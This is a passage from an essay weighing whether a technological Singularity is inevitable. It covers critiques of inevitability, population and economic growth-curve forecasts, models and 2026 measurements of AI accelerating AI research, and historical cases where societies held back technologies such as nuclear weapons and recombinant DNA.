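In More's view, a few such machines would change little, but millions working together could bring very swift improvements, though still no sudden break. Running that many is now fairly easy, because a company that has trained an AI system can run many copies at once. He also conceded that the step to much greater intelligence might take anything from years to centuries. The surge he described would be a slow Singularity if superhuman machines caused it. Vinge expected a fast transition but hoped for a slow one, replying that it "would be ever so much safer".

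Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan update More's argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). Two of them set out an earlier version in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do.

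Kapoor and colleagues classify others by whether they take AI's power seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. They call people technological determinists if they take only the power seriously and expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. They put many heads of AI companies in this group, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI's progress as the main way to keep people safe. Defenders of the status quo take only the obstacles seriously.

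Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. They agree with critics of determinism that AI may find drugs faster but that clinical trials will still take years, whereas a determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon. They ask how to make trials faster, for instance by doing some of the testing on computers. In their view people can remove such obstacles, so the timing of AI's effects depends partly on policy. They also think some obstacles do harm, and point to resistance to driverless cars that are already safer than human drivers. Vinge, by contrast, had feared that automation of this kind would fail for technical reasons.

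Their argument is strongest where hospitals, courts or schools have to adopt AI before it changes anything. It is weaker for research on AI itself, which happens inside a few companies that can adopt new tools without anyone's permission. If machines speed up that research, their abilities could advance a long way while hospitals are still running trials. Competition may also reduce these obstacles, because a new firm organised around AI from the start has no old habits to change. Some harmful uses, such as attacks on computer networks, do not depend on slow institutions.

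Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI could automate AI research by having leading AI agents carry out research projects and write them up. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers, which is good evidence that the agents could not yet replace a researcher, though such agents can still speed up human researchers. Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with results that are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. But much of AI research is easy to check, since developers can measure whether a new model predicts text better or costs less to train. Mathematics does not fit the division neatly either, because a computer can check a finished proof, but finding a way into a problem that has been open for decades is among the most open-ended kinds of research.

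If this view is right, people have more time to act, but they may still have as much to do. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they put less faith than MIRI does in keeping AI out of the wrong hands. They want societies to become more resilient to AI misuse and accidents, and they call resilience the most neglected defence.

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) is more dismissive. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, he ridicules the forecast *AI 2027*. In one version of that forecast, a superintelligence kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker points out that 2027, the year the forecasters had called most likely, was then about six weeks away, though he acknowledges that their median dates were later. A missed date would be evidence only against the forecast's timing.

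### Inevitability as a story

Other critics are more interested in why people say the Singularity must happen than in whether it will. Some think that calling it inevitable helps bring it about.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that sceptics and those they call transformationalists disagree more about history than about technology. Strong transformationalists think that AI will inevitably transform society, weak ones think this only likely, and sceptics doubt that AI will live up to such expectations. Much of the dispute depends on how long a period people have in mind and whether they expect past trends to continue, and an expert on neural networks has no special authority on either question. Fisher and Severini point out that when Vinge first published the claim, in 1983, he was more certain of the outcome than of how it would happen, and thought that the technical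 details were "not important". He added the argument from competition only ten years later.

They also recall the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 noticed how regularly coal output doubled and proposed a general "Law of Acceleration". He later extended it to human thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commentators, suspected that this is a common mistake. People get excited about whichever trend is about to peak, he wrote, and had done so with population, energy and space travel before computers. Vinge granted the point but thought computers were different, because computing power has a plausible connection to superhuman intelligence, while coal had little.

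Fisher and Severini go too far if they mean that technical evidence can't settle much. They list whether something other than a brain can reason as a non-technical question, yet evidence from the machines of 2026 helps a good deal to answer it. Their more important point is that belief in a coming transformation makes people hurry to be first. In the game described earlier, even frightened countries hold back only if they trust each other to do the same. A government that thinks the Singularity is inevitable expects somebody to build the machine, so it builds one too, and its rival then loses its reason to hold back.

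James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes a more political charge in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025). He writes of "the manufacture of inevitability" by people who warn of superintelligence while racing to build it. He argues that their warnings make them look indispensable and help to justify enormous investment and light regulation. When executives say that nobody can stop progress, he thinks they mean that nobody can stop them. He also notes that people have been promising human-level AI in a couple of decades since the middle of the last century. Because the date keeps receding, it stays near enough to attract money but too distant for anyone to be held to account.

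Some of this is plainly right, and the essay by Barnett and colleagues, with its job advertisement, is an example. Vinge had already noted in his 1998 reply to Yudkowsky that calling something both good and inevitable is persuasive, and that many successful ideologies have done so whether or not their claims were true. He added that the claims are sometimes true.

A speaker's interest in a claim is a reason to discount their word for it, but it does not make the claim false. Tyre dealers profit from telling drivers that tyres wear out, which is true. If a company would call superintelligence inevitable whether or not it was, its saying so is no evidence either way, and people have to look at the arguments. The argument from competition is as good or bad in a company's advertisement as it was in Vinge's paper, which he wrote long before anyone was selling superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares,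 who want the work shut down, also expect companies to build superintelligence unless governments stop them. Critics have interests too, and Kapoor and colleagues, for example, published their essay to announce a new research organisation.

O'Sullivan's best argument, which does not depend on anyone's motives, is that the prediction of a Singularity comes true because it "commanded resources" and not because it was accurate to begin with. As money and researchers flow into one kind of AI, other kinds go without. A bank run works in much the same way, since a sound bank can fail once enough depositors believe it will. Those depositors turn out to be correct, but the failure was not inevitable, because it would not have happened if they had believed something else. If O'Sullivan is right, people who call the Singularity inevitable are wrong, but it may still happen because enough others believe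 them.

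## Whether the transition can be dated

O'Sullivan complained that the promised date of human-level AI keeps receding. Some people who named dates were guessing. Others fitted a curve to past growth and extended it, and their dates depended heavily on the kind of curve they used.

Under exponential growth, a quantity grows by the same proportion every year. Savings at 7 per cent interest double about every ten years, whether they amount to a hundred dollars or a million. The curve becomes very steep but never reaches infinity. Under hyperbolic growth, the rate of growth rises with size, so each doubling is faster than the last. If the first doubling takes 100 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, an unlimited number of doublings fit into 200 years, and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date.

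Since no real population or economy can become infinite, growth must stop following the curve before that date. The date only limits how long the formula can hold. It doesn't follow that a superhuman machine, or anything else in particular, will arrive then.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, calculated that the world's population would reach infinity on 13 November 2026 if it went on growing as it had for two thousand years. Crowded animals compete for food, so biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets larger. People can communicate and cooperate, however, so the three supposed that a larger human population might cope better with nature and grow faster. Their equation was

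dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k)

where *N* is the number of people, *t* is the date, and *a* and *k* are constants. With an exponent of exactly 1, growth would be exponential. With any larger exponent, the solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where *K* is another constant. The population becomes infinite when *t* reaches *t*₀.

They gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and chose the constants that minimised the squared errors. This gave a *t*₀ of 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, a *K* of 1.79 × 10¹¹ and a *k* of 0.99. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7 per cent. Because *k* is close to 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until *t*₀, and it doubles in half the remaining time.

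In 1960, 66.87 years were left. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives about 64, and 179 billion divided by 64 is 2.8 billion. In 2025 only 1.87 years were left, and the same calculation gives 96 billion.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The population stayed slightly above the formula's prediction until the 1990s, although its growth rate had peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s. The rate has since fallen below 1 per cent, whereas the formula required it to rise from 1.5 per cent in 1960 to 3.7 per cent in 2000 and more than 50 per cent in 2025.

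*End of the world in 2026?*, a short reworking of the model, blames the original's lack of any limit on resources. That explanation fits the record poorly, because birth rates fell first in rich countries, where food was plentiful. In what demographers call the demographic transition, people chose to have smaller families as they became richer and fewer of their children died.

The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The three did not expect an infinite population. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a way to hold the population steady, which in 1960 would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, thinks the paper was tongue-in-cheek and that the three expected social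 or ecological limits to curb growth.

Birth rates fell by more than half. Some governments pushed for this, China's very harshly, but much of the fall came from couples thinking about their own families, not the world's population. A trend that had fitted two thousand years of estimates ended within a few decades, and nothing in those estimates indicated that it would. Von Foerster and colleagues had treated the long record as evidence for the trend, calculating that Charlemagne could have forecast the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30.

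In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that AI could restore the feedback that once made economic growth accelerate. More people had produced more ideas, and better technology had then fed more people. After about 1960, extra wealth no longer led to enough extra people, and the world economy stopped accelerating. Machines such as tractors replaced human muscle, but they could not invent anything. If AI systems can do research, money can once again buy more researchers, whose discoveries bring in more money. Alexander thought this could happen even if the machines were not much smarter than people, though he expected another bottleneck eventually.

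This explains why the curve fit the data and why it later stopped fitting, which a fitted formula can't do alone. But it gives no date, because it doesn't determine when machines will be able to do research. Rich countries also employed many more researchers after 1960 without their economies growing any faster. Alexander partly explains this by saying that discoveries get harder to make, but that would slow machine researchers too.

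### One curve or several

Hanson had argued in 1998 that improvements get harder to find, but in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) he described a history in which growth repeatedly sped up. He fitted a combination of exponential curves to estimates of world output going back two million years. Output doubled roughly every 220,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years when they farmed, and every 6 years in the industrial era. Each era multiplied output by a few hundred before a much faster one took over. If growth sped up by a similar factor again, output would double every week or two. Hanson thought the pattern "weakly" suggested that this might happen within a century.

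He was right to call the evidence weak. Three eras contain only two transitions, which provide little evidence about the size or timing of a third. He also did not base his prediction of the next era on any technology, so his method would give the same answer whatever researchers were working on.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, an economist at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a single accelerating curve to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention could change growth for a long time. The model gave a range of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047. Roodman did not take the infinity literally. He concluded that the world economy may be unstable over long periods, and that it could collapse as well as explode. Recent growth has been slower than his curve predicts.

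Hanson and Roodman reached such different conclusions partly because the early figures are so poor. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BCE, so economists estimate it from guesses about population and living standards. Such rough estimates make it very hard to tell a smooth acceleration from a few sudden jumps. The difference matters a great deal for forecasting, because only the smooth curve implies a date for the transition.

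The inventor Ray Kurzweil is best known for a third approach, the law of accelerating returns. He holds that each generation of technology helps people make the next, and that when one kind of technology nears its limits, another replaces it. His main evidence is the growth in the amount of computing a dollar could buy, from the mechanical calculators of about 1900, through relays and vacuum tubes, to modern chips. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he used this trend to predict that machines would match human intelligence by 2029. He dated the Singularity to 2045, when he expected the machines built that year to have a billion times the combined intelligence of everyone alive in 2005.

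So 2045 is the year when a steadily growing quantity passes a threshold that Kurzweil chose, not a point where a curve reaches infinity. Thorstad's objection that performance often rises much more slowly than computing power applies here, because a billionfold increase in computing may produce a far smaller increase in intelligence.

Kurzweil also plotted 27 milestones, compiled by the physicist Theodore Modis, from the first stars to the internet. The gaps between them shrink over time, a pattern Kurzweil called exponential. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, points out that an exponential curve has no singularity, and that a hyperbola fits the milestones almost perfectly. In Korotayev's formula, the number of milestones per year is 2.054/(2029 − *t*). This gives about one milestone per thousand years in the first century, one per hundred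 years around 1829, and an infinite rate in 2029.

The fit is less impressive than it looks because people notice more turning points in recent history than in remote history, and a list made that way will show acceleration even if there was none. Korotayev notes that another physicist, Alexander Panov, independently compiled a list with the same shape, but Panov was looking back from the same period and could easily have had the same bias. The formula implies about five new milestones comparable to the wheel or the Industrial Revolution between 2000 and late 2026, but nobody can check this because there is no rule for what counts as a milestone.

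### How the old dates have fared

| Forecaster | Main basis | Date | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | World population | Infinite population in 2026, give or take 5.5 years | Wrong |
| Good, 1965 | Judgement | Ultraintelligent machine more likely than not by 2000 | Did not happen |
| Vinge, 1993 | Computer hardware | Between 2005 and 2030 | Still open |
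| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Judgement | AI far above human level in 2020 | Did not happen |
| Hanson, 2000 | Eras of economic growth | New era perhaps within a century | Still open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Computing per dollar | Human-level AI by 2029, Singularity in 2045 | Still open |
| Roodman, 2020 | World output | Median of 2047 | Still open |

Good's forecast failed only in a limited sense, because he called the event slightly more likely than not, and events with those odds fail to happen nearly half the time. Vinge made a stronger claim, writing that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. As of late 2026, AI systems are not yet better than people at nearly all mental work, but he could still turn out to be right.

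It may be hard to agree on whether a forecast of the Singularity's date was right. If machines overtake people in mathematics in one year and in managing a company several years later, greater-than-human intelligence will have no obvious arrival date. Forecasters can then claim success or excuse a failure by choosing the definition that suits them.

Not every predicted date has moved later, however. Since about 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has given about even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. Even if all the early forecasts had failed, that would be modest evidence about later ones, because people forecasting in 2026 can measure what machines do and how quickly they improve, while I. J. Good had never seen a machine hold a conversation.

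### When AI supplies the research

Growth models of the whole economy leave out the process Good described, in which machines improve machines. To model this process with a simple equation, suppose that AI capability is proportional to the total effort ever spent on AI research, raised to the power *r*. Each doubling of that total then multiplies capability by 2^*r*.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, so the effort each year is proportional to their capability. Doubling the total again takes twice as much work as the previous doubling, but the systems are now 2^*r* times as productive, so it takes 2/2^*r*, or 2^(1 − *r*), times as long.

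If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before, and if *r* is 0.7, it takes about 23 per cent longer. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take | Capability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 4,096 |
| 1.0 | 1 year | 10 years | 1,024 |
| 0.7 | 6.5 years | 30 years | 128 |

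The dispute over diminishing returns is about whether *r* is above or below 1. When *r* is above 1, the curve is a hyperbola, and at 1.2 it reaches infinity in a little under eight years. Von Foerster's population equation has the same form with *r* at about 2, which is why each doubling took half as long as the last. When *r* is below 1, capability still grows without limit, but more and more slowly.

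Nobody knows *r* precisely. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 in 2025, with 1.2 in the middle. At the bottom of the range each doubling takes half as long again as the last, and at the top it takes a sixth as long. If the probability is spread evenly across the range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that *r* is above 1 is about 58 per cent. They also expected returns to fall as software approached its limits. They estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that fully automating the research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten.

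Measuring *r* is difficult because past progress did not come only from researchers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of data and designs from different years. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the computing needed for a given performance about 12-fold, while better designs cut it 3.7-fold. If companies got much of that data by buying or collecting more of it, attributing all the progress to research effort will overestimate *r*. The overestimate matters less if AI systems can prepare better data themselves. The experiments were also far smaller than the training of a leading model.

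The equation also leaves out computing power. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a machine that thinks of a thousand experiments a day does little to speed up research if it can run only ten.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026 outsiders got their first detailed look at this feedback inside a leading AI company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and found that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration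 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's investigators found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used a three-step calculation to work out how much faster the research itself must be going. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

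1. A model's capability depends on the computing used to train it and on how efficiently it uses that computing. If computing grows no faster than before, efficiency has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding more efficient methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, results rise with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase four- to ninefold.
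3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months of this, the increase has to be larger still, perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about twelvefold, which is surprisingly close to this. Cotra calculated that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration kept compounding, but called this extrapolation naive. The same arithmetic is also a reason for caution, because on these assumptions a tenfold increase in labour has only doubled progress.

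The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its dates within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

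Their forecasts had moved before. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a machine that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group reported little further change. Even its most aggressive forecast then gave less than a 4 per cent chance to the acceleration that it now infers from METR's figures. The model had predicted progress that was too slow, so its error gives no reason to expect a later date. But an error that large over three months makes the model's forecasts for the following year less reliable.

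*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) is more cautious than the AI Futures Project. It divides the feedback into three stages: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson thinks the evidence for the first stage is much stronger than before, but the evidence for the second is only slightly stronger. A doubling of progress without faster growth in computing counts against the most extreme view of the bottleneck, in which extra labour hardly helps. It does not show whether a chip shortage would stop the speed-up at several times the present pace. Davidson gives no new figure for *r* and calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

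### Lasting acceleration or a single step

The speed-up at Anthropic may have another cause. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), noticed that OpenAI's models had also begun improving about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were not good enough to help much with research. That change came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and are produced with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful answers. Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. In that case each company sped up once, and there is little reason to expect another speed-up.

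The wider record gives this some support. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability index, found that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. In another analysis, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve, including a hyperbola, to part of the record and checked how well each predicted the rest. On three of four measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models rose roughly two to three times as fast as the other.

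The same question arises with METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete half the time, judged by how long the task takes a person. According to Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, but the doubling time was 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. By early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days or so. A hyperbola would produce shrinking doubling times like these. But Greenblatt attributed the faster pace to rising spending on reinforcement learning, and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once that spending was a large share of the total. Shortly after a jump, a steeper exponential looks much like a hyperbola, so these few years of data leave open the same question that Hanson and Roodman dispute over thousands of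 years of data.

In November, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, its record of pretraining loss. A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which released the record, argues that this measure is central to understanding progress in AI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis written for METR, found that across 13 models the logarithmic loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

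This too could be a single step. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model released around the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Such a backlog of research can produce a sudden drop without any feedback from AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions the worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, but doubts this.

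Loss is also an incomplete guide to capability. It hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss leaves this out. So the sevenfold change does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

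People who run AI laboratories have also moved their dates closer. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence within two to three years, meaning a system with the full range of human mental abilities. In November, according to the news site Digg, Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with a provisional figure of 65 per cent. His standard is lower, a machine that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. Neither is the Singularity in Vinge's sense, though either might come shortly before it. Both men know things that outsiders do not, but their company benefits if people believe them.

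### What the dates assume

The best argument for inevitability from a trend is that the trend has survived major disruptions. Kurzweil points out that computing per dollar kept rising through two world wars and the Great Depression. But none of those events was an attempt to stop computers from improving, and the wars gave governments more reason to pay for them. The long-run trend in population growth also survived the Black Death, but it ended when enough couples wanted fewer children.

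Each method assumes something about how people will behave. Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that families would stay large. Kurzweil's trend continues only if companies keep paying for better chips, and the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". These assumptions may well be correct, but the curves provide no evidence for them. If they hold because rivals are afraid to stop, the forecast rests on Vinge's argument from competition and uses the curve only to set the date.

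An *r* above 1 would come closest to removing people from the process, because progress could then accelerate on existing chips without more investment. People would still have to supply the electricity and leave the machines running, but they would have much less time to change course. In the earlier example, ten doublings took under six years at an *r* of 1.2 and 30 years at 0.7. The equation applies only once machines do the research, so it can't show that people will let them reach that point.

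A single probability can hide this dependence on choice. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of superhuman AI by some date if nobody intervenes, and a 20 per cent chance that governments stop it first. The forecaster will report a 64 per cent chance overall. That is a reasonable summary for a bystander, but a government deciding whether to intervene would be wrong to treat it as fixed, because the figure depends partly on what that government decides. In the post where Lifland and colleagues predict a superhuman researcher in 2027, they also call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, to keep the prediction from coming true.

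## Whether societies have given up technologies that pay

Every forecast of the Singularity's date assumes that nobody will stop the work. Barnett and colleagues think nobody could stop it, because people fail to hold back technologies that give their owners a fast and very large advantage. The best evidence is the history of technological restraint (deliberate decisions not to develop or use a technology that people could have had), which few researchers have studied systematically.

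### How researchers chose their cases

AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace helped to found, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project counts a case only if somebody had reason to expect substantial value from a technology and passed it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. A company that gives up a profitable product on ethical grounds qualifies, but one that refuses to build a machine because the machine would probably kill the company's own staff does not.

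This fits one possible future for AI quite well, in which the builders are confident that a machine is safe but other people aren't convinced. The project's researchers are investigating when objections of that kind can overcome a large incentive. They find candidate cases by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then choose the promising ones and record how much value the actor gave up and why. Candidates include geoengineering and trials that would have infected volunteers with covid to test vaccines sooner. The method produces case studies, but it can't show how often people resist such incentives, because nobody counts the times they give in.

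The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has surveyed a much wider range of technologies. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many at the time thought them inevitable. Maas says the whole survey includes about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need a good deal of analysis.

Some of the delays happened because nobody noticed an opportunity. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle, in 1733. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned the mills. Both cases count against the claim that inventions follow soon after they become possible, but neither is restraint in the sense used here, since nobody considered the technology and refused it.

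The cases of abandonment are also mixed. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it, but a country with thousands of ordinary hydrogen bombs had little use for it. In 1963 the United States put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, then dropped the scheme when communications satellites made it unnecessary. Maas also includes early electric cars, which he thinks lost ground in America because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. The batteries' short range seems at least as good an explanation.

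Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to establish. Sometimes people thought a technology would not work or would cost too much. A committee ended OGAS, a proposed Soviet computer network, and rivalries between institutions ended or delayed other projects. Maas finds only a few cases in which people seem to have held back because of risks, treaties, their country's reputation or public pressure. Those cases are the most relevant to anyone who wants governments to refuse superintelligence deliberately. The others still help in forecasting whether a technology will be built, whatever the reason.

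### Eight cases compared

The table compares eight cases on the points that matter most to the argument from competition. The entries are judgements, and historians would dispute some of them.

| Technology | Gain to the builder | Substitutes | Who could build it | Could others see cheating? | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Japan | Large in war, small in peace | Swords and bows | Gunsmiths in a few towns | Usually | About 250 years, never complete |
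| Nuclear power | Moderate | Coal, gas, hydroelectricity | A few dozen countries | Yes | Decades, in some countries |
| Nuclear weapons | Overwhelming in war | An ally's protection | A few dozen countries | Tests, yes; early work, often not | Most countries still hold back; nine have them |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Nuclear weapons | Many countries | Hardly | Since 1969 in the US; the Soviet Union cheated for about 20 years |
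| Chemicals that destroy ozone | Large | Yes, within a few years | Chemical companies | Yes, from air samples | Since 1987, with one large known breach |
| Human cloning | Small and slow | Other fertility treatment | Many laboratories | Often not | Since the 1990s |
| Recombinant DNA | Very large, but over years | Few | Perhaps a hundred laboratories | Hardly | About seven months, then safety rules |
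| Strong encryption | Large | Weaker encryption | Any good programmer | Hardly | Less than ten years |

Nuclear weapons are the most important case. By Maas's count, governments started or considered between 31 and 38 programmes and abandoned most of them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it now. South Africa built six bombs and then took them apart. The governments that abandoned their programmes gave up an enormous military advantage, though many had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them.

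The countries that decided against having nuclear weapons did so after the first bomb existed. Their decisions show that countries can decline to copy a technology, but not whether anyone could have prevented its invention. If a single superintelligence is enough to start the Singularity, a treaty that limited the technology to nine owners would fail to prevent it. If the transition instead spreads slowly through many countries, limits on who has the technology could still do a lot of good.

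The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and a treaty banning them came into force in 1975 without any provision for inspections. The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty while setting up a secret programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

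Vinge predicted that frightened governments would cheat, and the Soviet programme is the clearest example of one doing so. But it gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage, and the United States did not restart its own programme, partly because it could rely on nuclear weapons instead. A country that discovered a rival's secret superintelligence might have no such alternative.

Cheating on a ban is much easier to detect when it leaves a trace. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and manufacturers soon found replacements. In 2018 scientists measuring the air found that somebody was making one of the banned chemicals again. They later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell after Chinese authorities acted. Training an AI model leaves no such trace in the air, though a large data centre uses enough electricity for outsiders to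 notice.

In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied, even though almost nobody could have detected a breach. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that increased with the danger, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The American government turned these precautions into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them within a few years as the experiments proved safer than many had feared. Human insulin made by bacteria with recombinant DNA reached patients in 1982.

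So researchers can hold back from something very valuable for a while. But this pause was meant to be temporary. It lasted about seven months, covered only some experiments and came before companies had invested much in the field.

Nobody is known to have cloned a person since scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. One Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, broke a similar norm against editing the genes of babies, but the practice did not spread. In 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered when they were embryos, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years.

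The American attempt to control encryption failed fastest. In the 1990s the government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let officials decode private messages. It investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann for three years after his encryption software spread abroad, but never charged him. It lifted most of the export controls on encryption in 2000, when anyone could already copy the software over the internet for free. Trained AI models are just as easy to copy, so MIRI's draft treaty concentrates on the chips that train them, which are harder to copy.

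### The rule about overwhelming advantages

Barnett and colleagues explain such outcomes by proposing that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" that nothing else can provide. They therefore do not count nuclear power as a counterexample. Austria's voters narrowly decided in 1978 not to switch on a reactor that the country had already built, but it could get electricity from other sources. Human cloning at first looks to them like a real counterexample, but they point out that it would take many decades to give a country any competitive advantage and has been feasible for only one generation.

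The eight cases fit this rule fairly well. The longest-lasting worldwide restraints were on ozone-destroying chemicals, which had substitutes, and on cloning, which offered little benefit. None of the eight is an example of people preventing the arrival of a technology that was quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable. Only nuclear weapons clearly met all three conditions, and several countries built them.

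Their other historical examples are weaker. Catholic monarchs censored printers but used presses themselves. Britain banned the export of industrial machines to keep the benefit of using them. While the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, Americans could still use it at home. In each case a government wanted to control who used a technology, or for what, and everyone it shut out had a reason to evade the controls. None of these governments was trying to do without the technology, so their failures are poor evidence about what would happen if rivals agreed to hold back.

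Whether an advantage is overwhelming also depends on circumstances people can change. From the early seventeenth century the Tokugawa shoguns ruled a Japan at peace and kept most foreigners out, so a lord without the latest guns did not lose his land. The shoguns restricted gunmaking for about 250 years, although many farmers kept guns to drive off animals. The arrangement broke down after American warships arrived in 1853. West Germany and Japan later did without nuclear weapons because the United States had promised to defend them, and both became rich.

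The rule could therefore be true without making superintelligence inevitable. Governments can reduce what a rival gains by building it alone, for instance by guaranteeing each other's security or sharing the benefits of the AI they do allow. This is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI also makes a country richer, and no ally's promise would make up for falling behind economically.

### Whether the rule can be refuted

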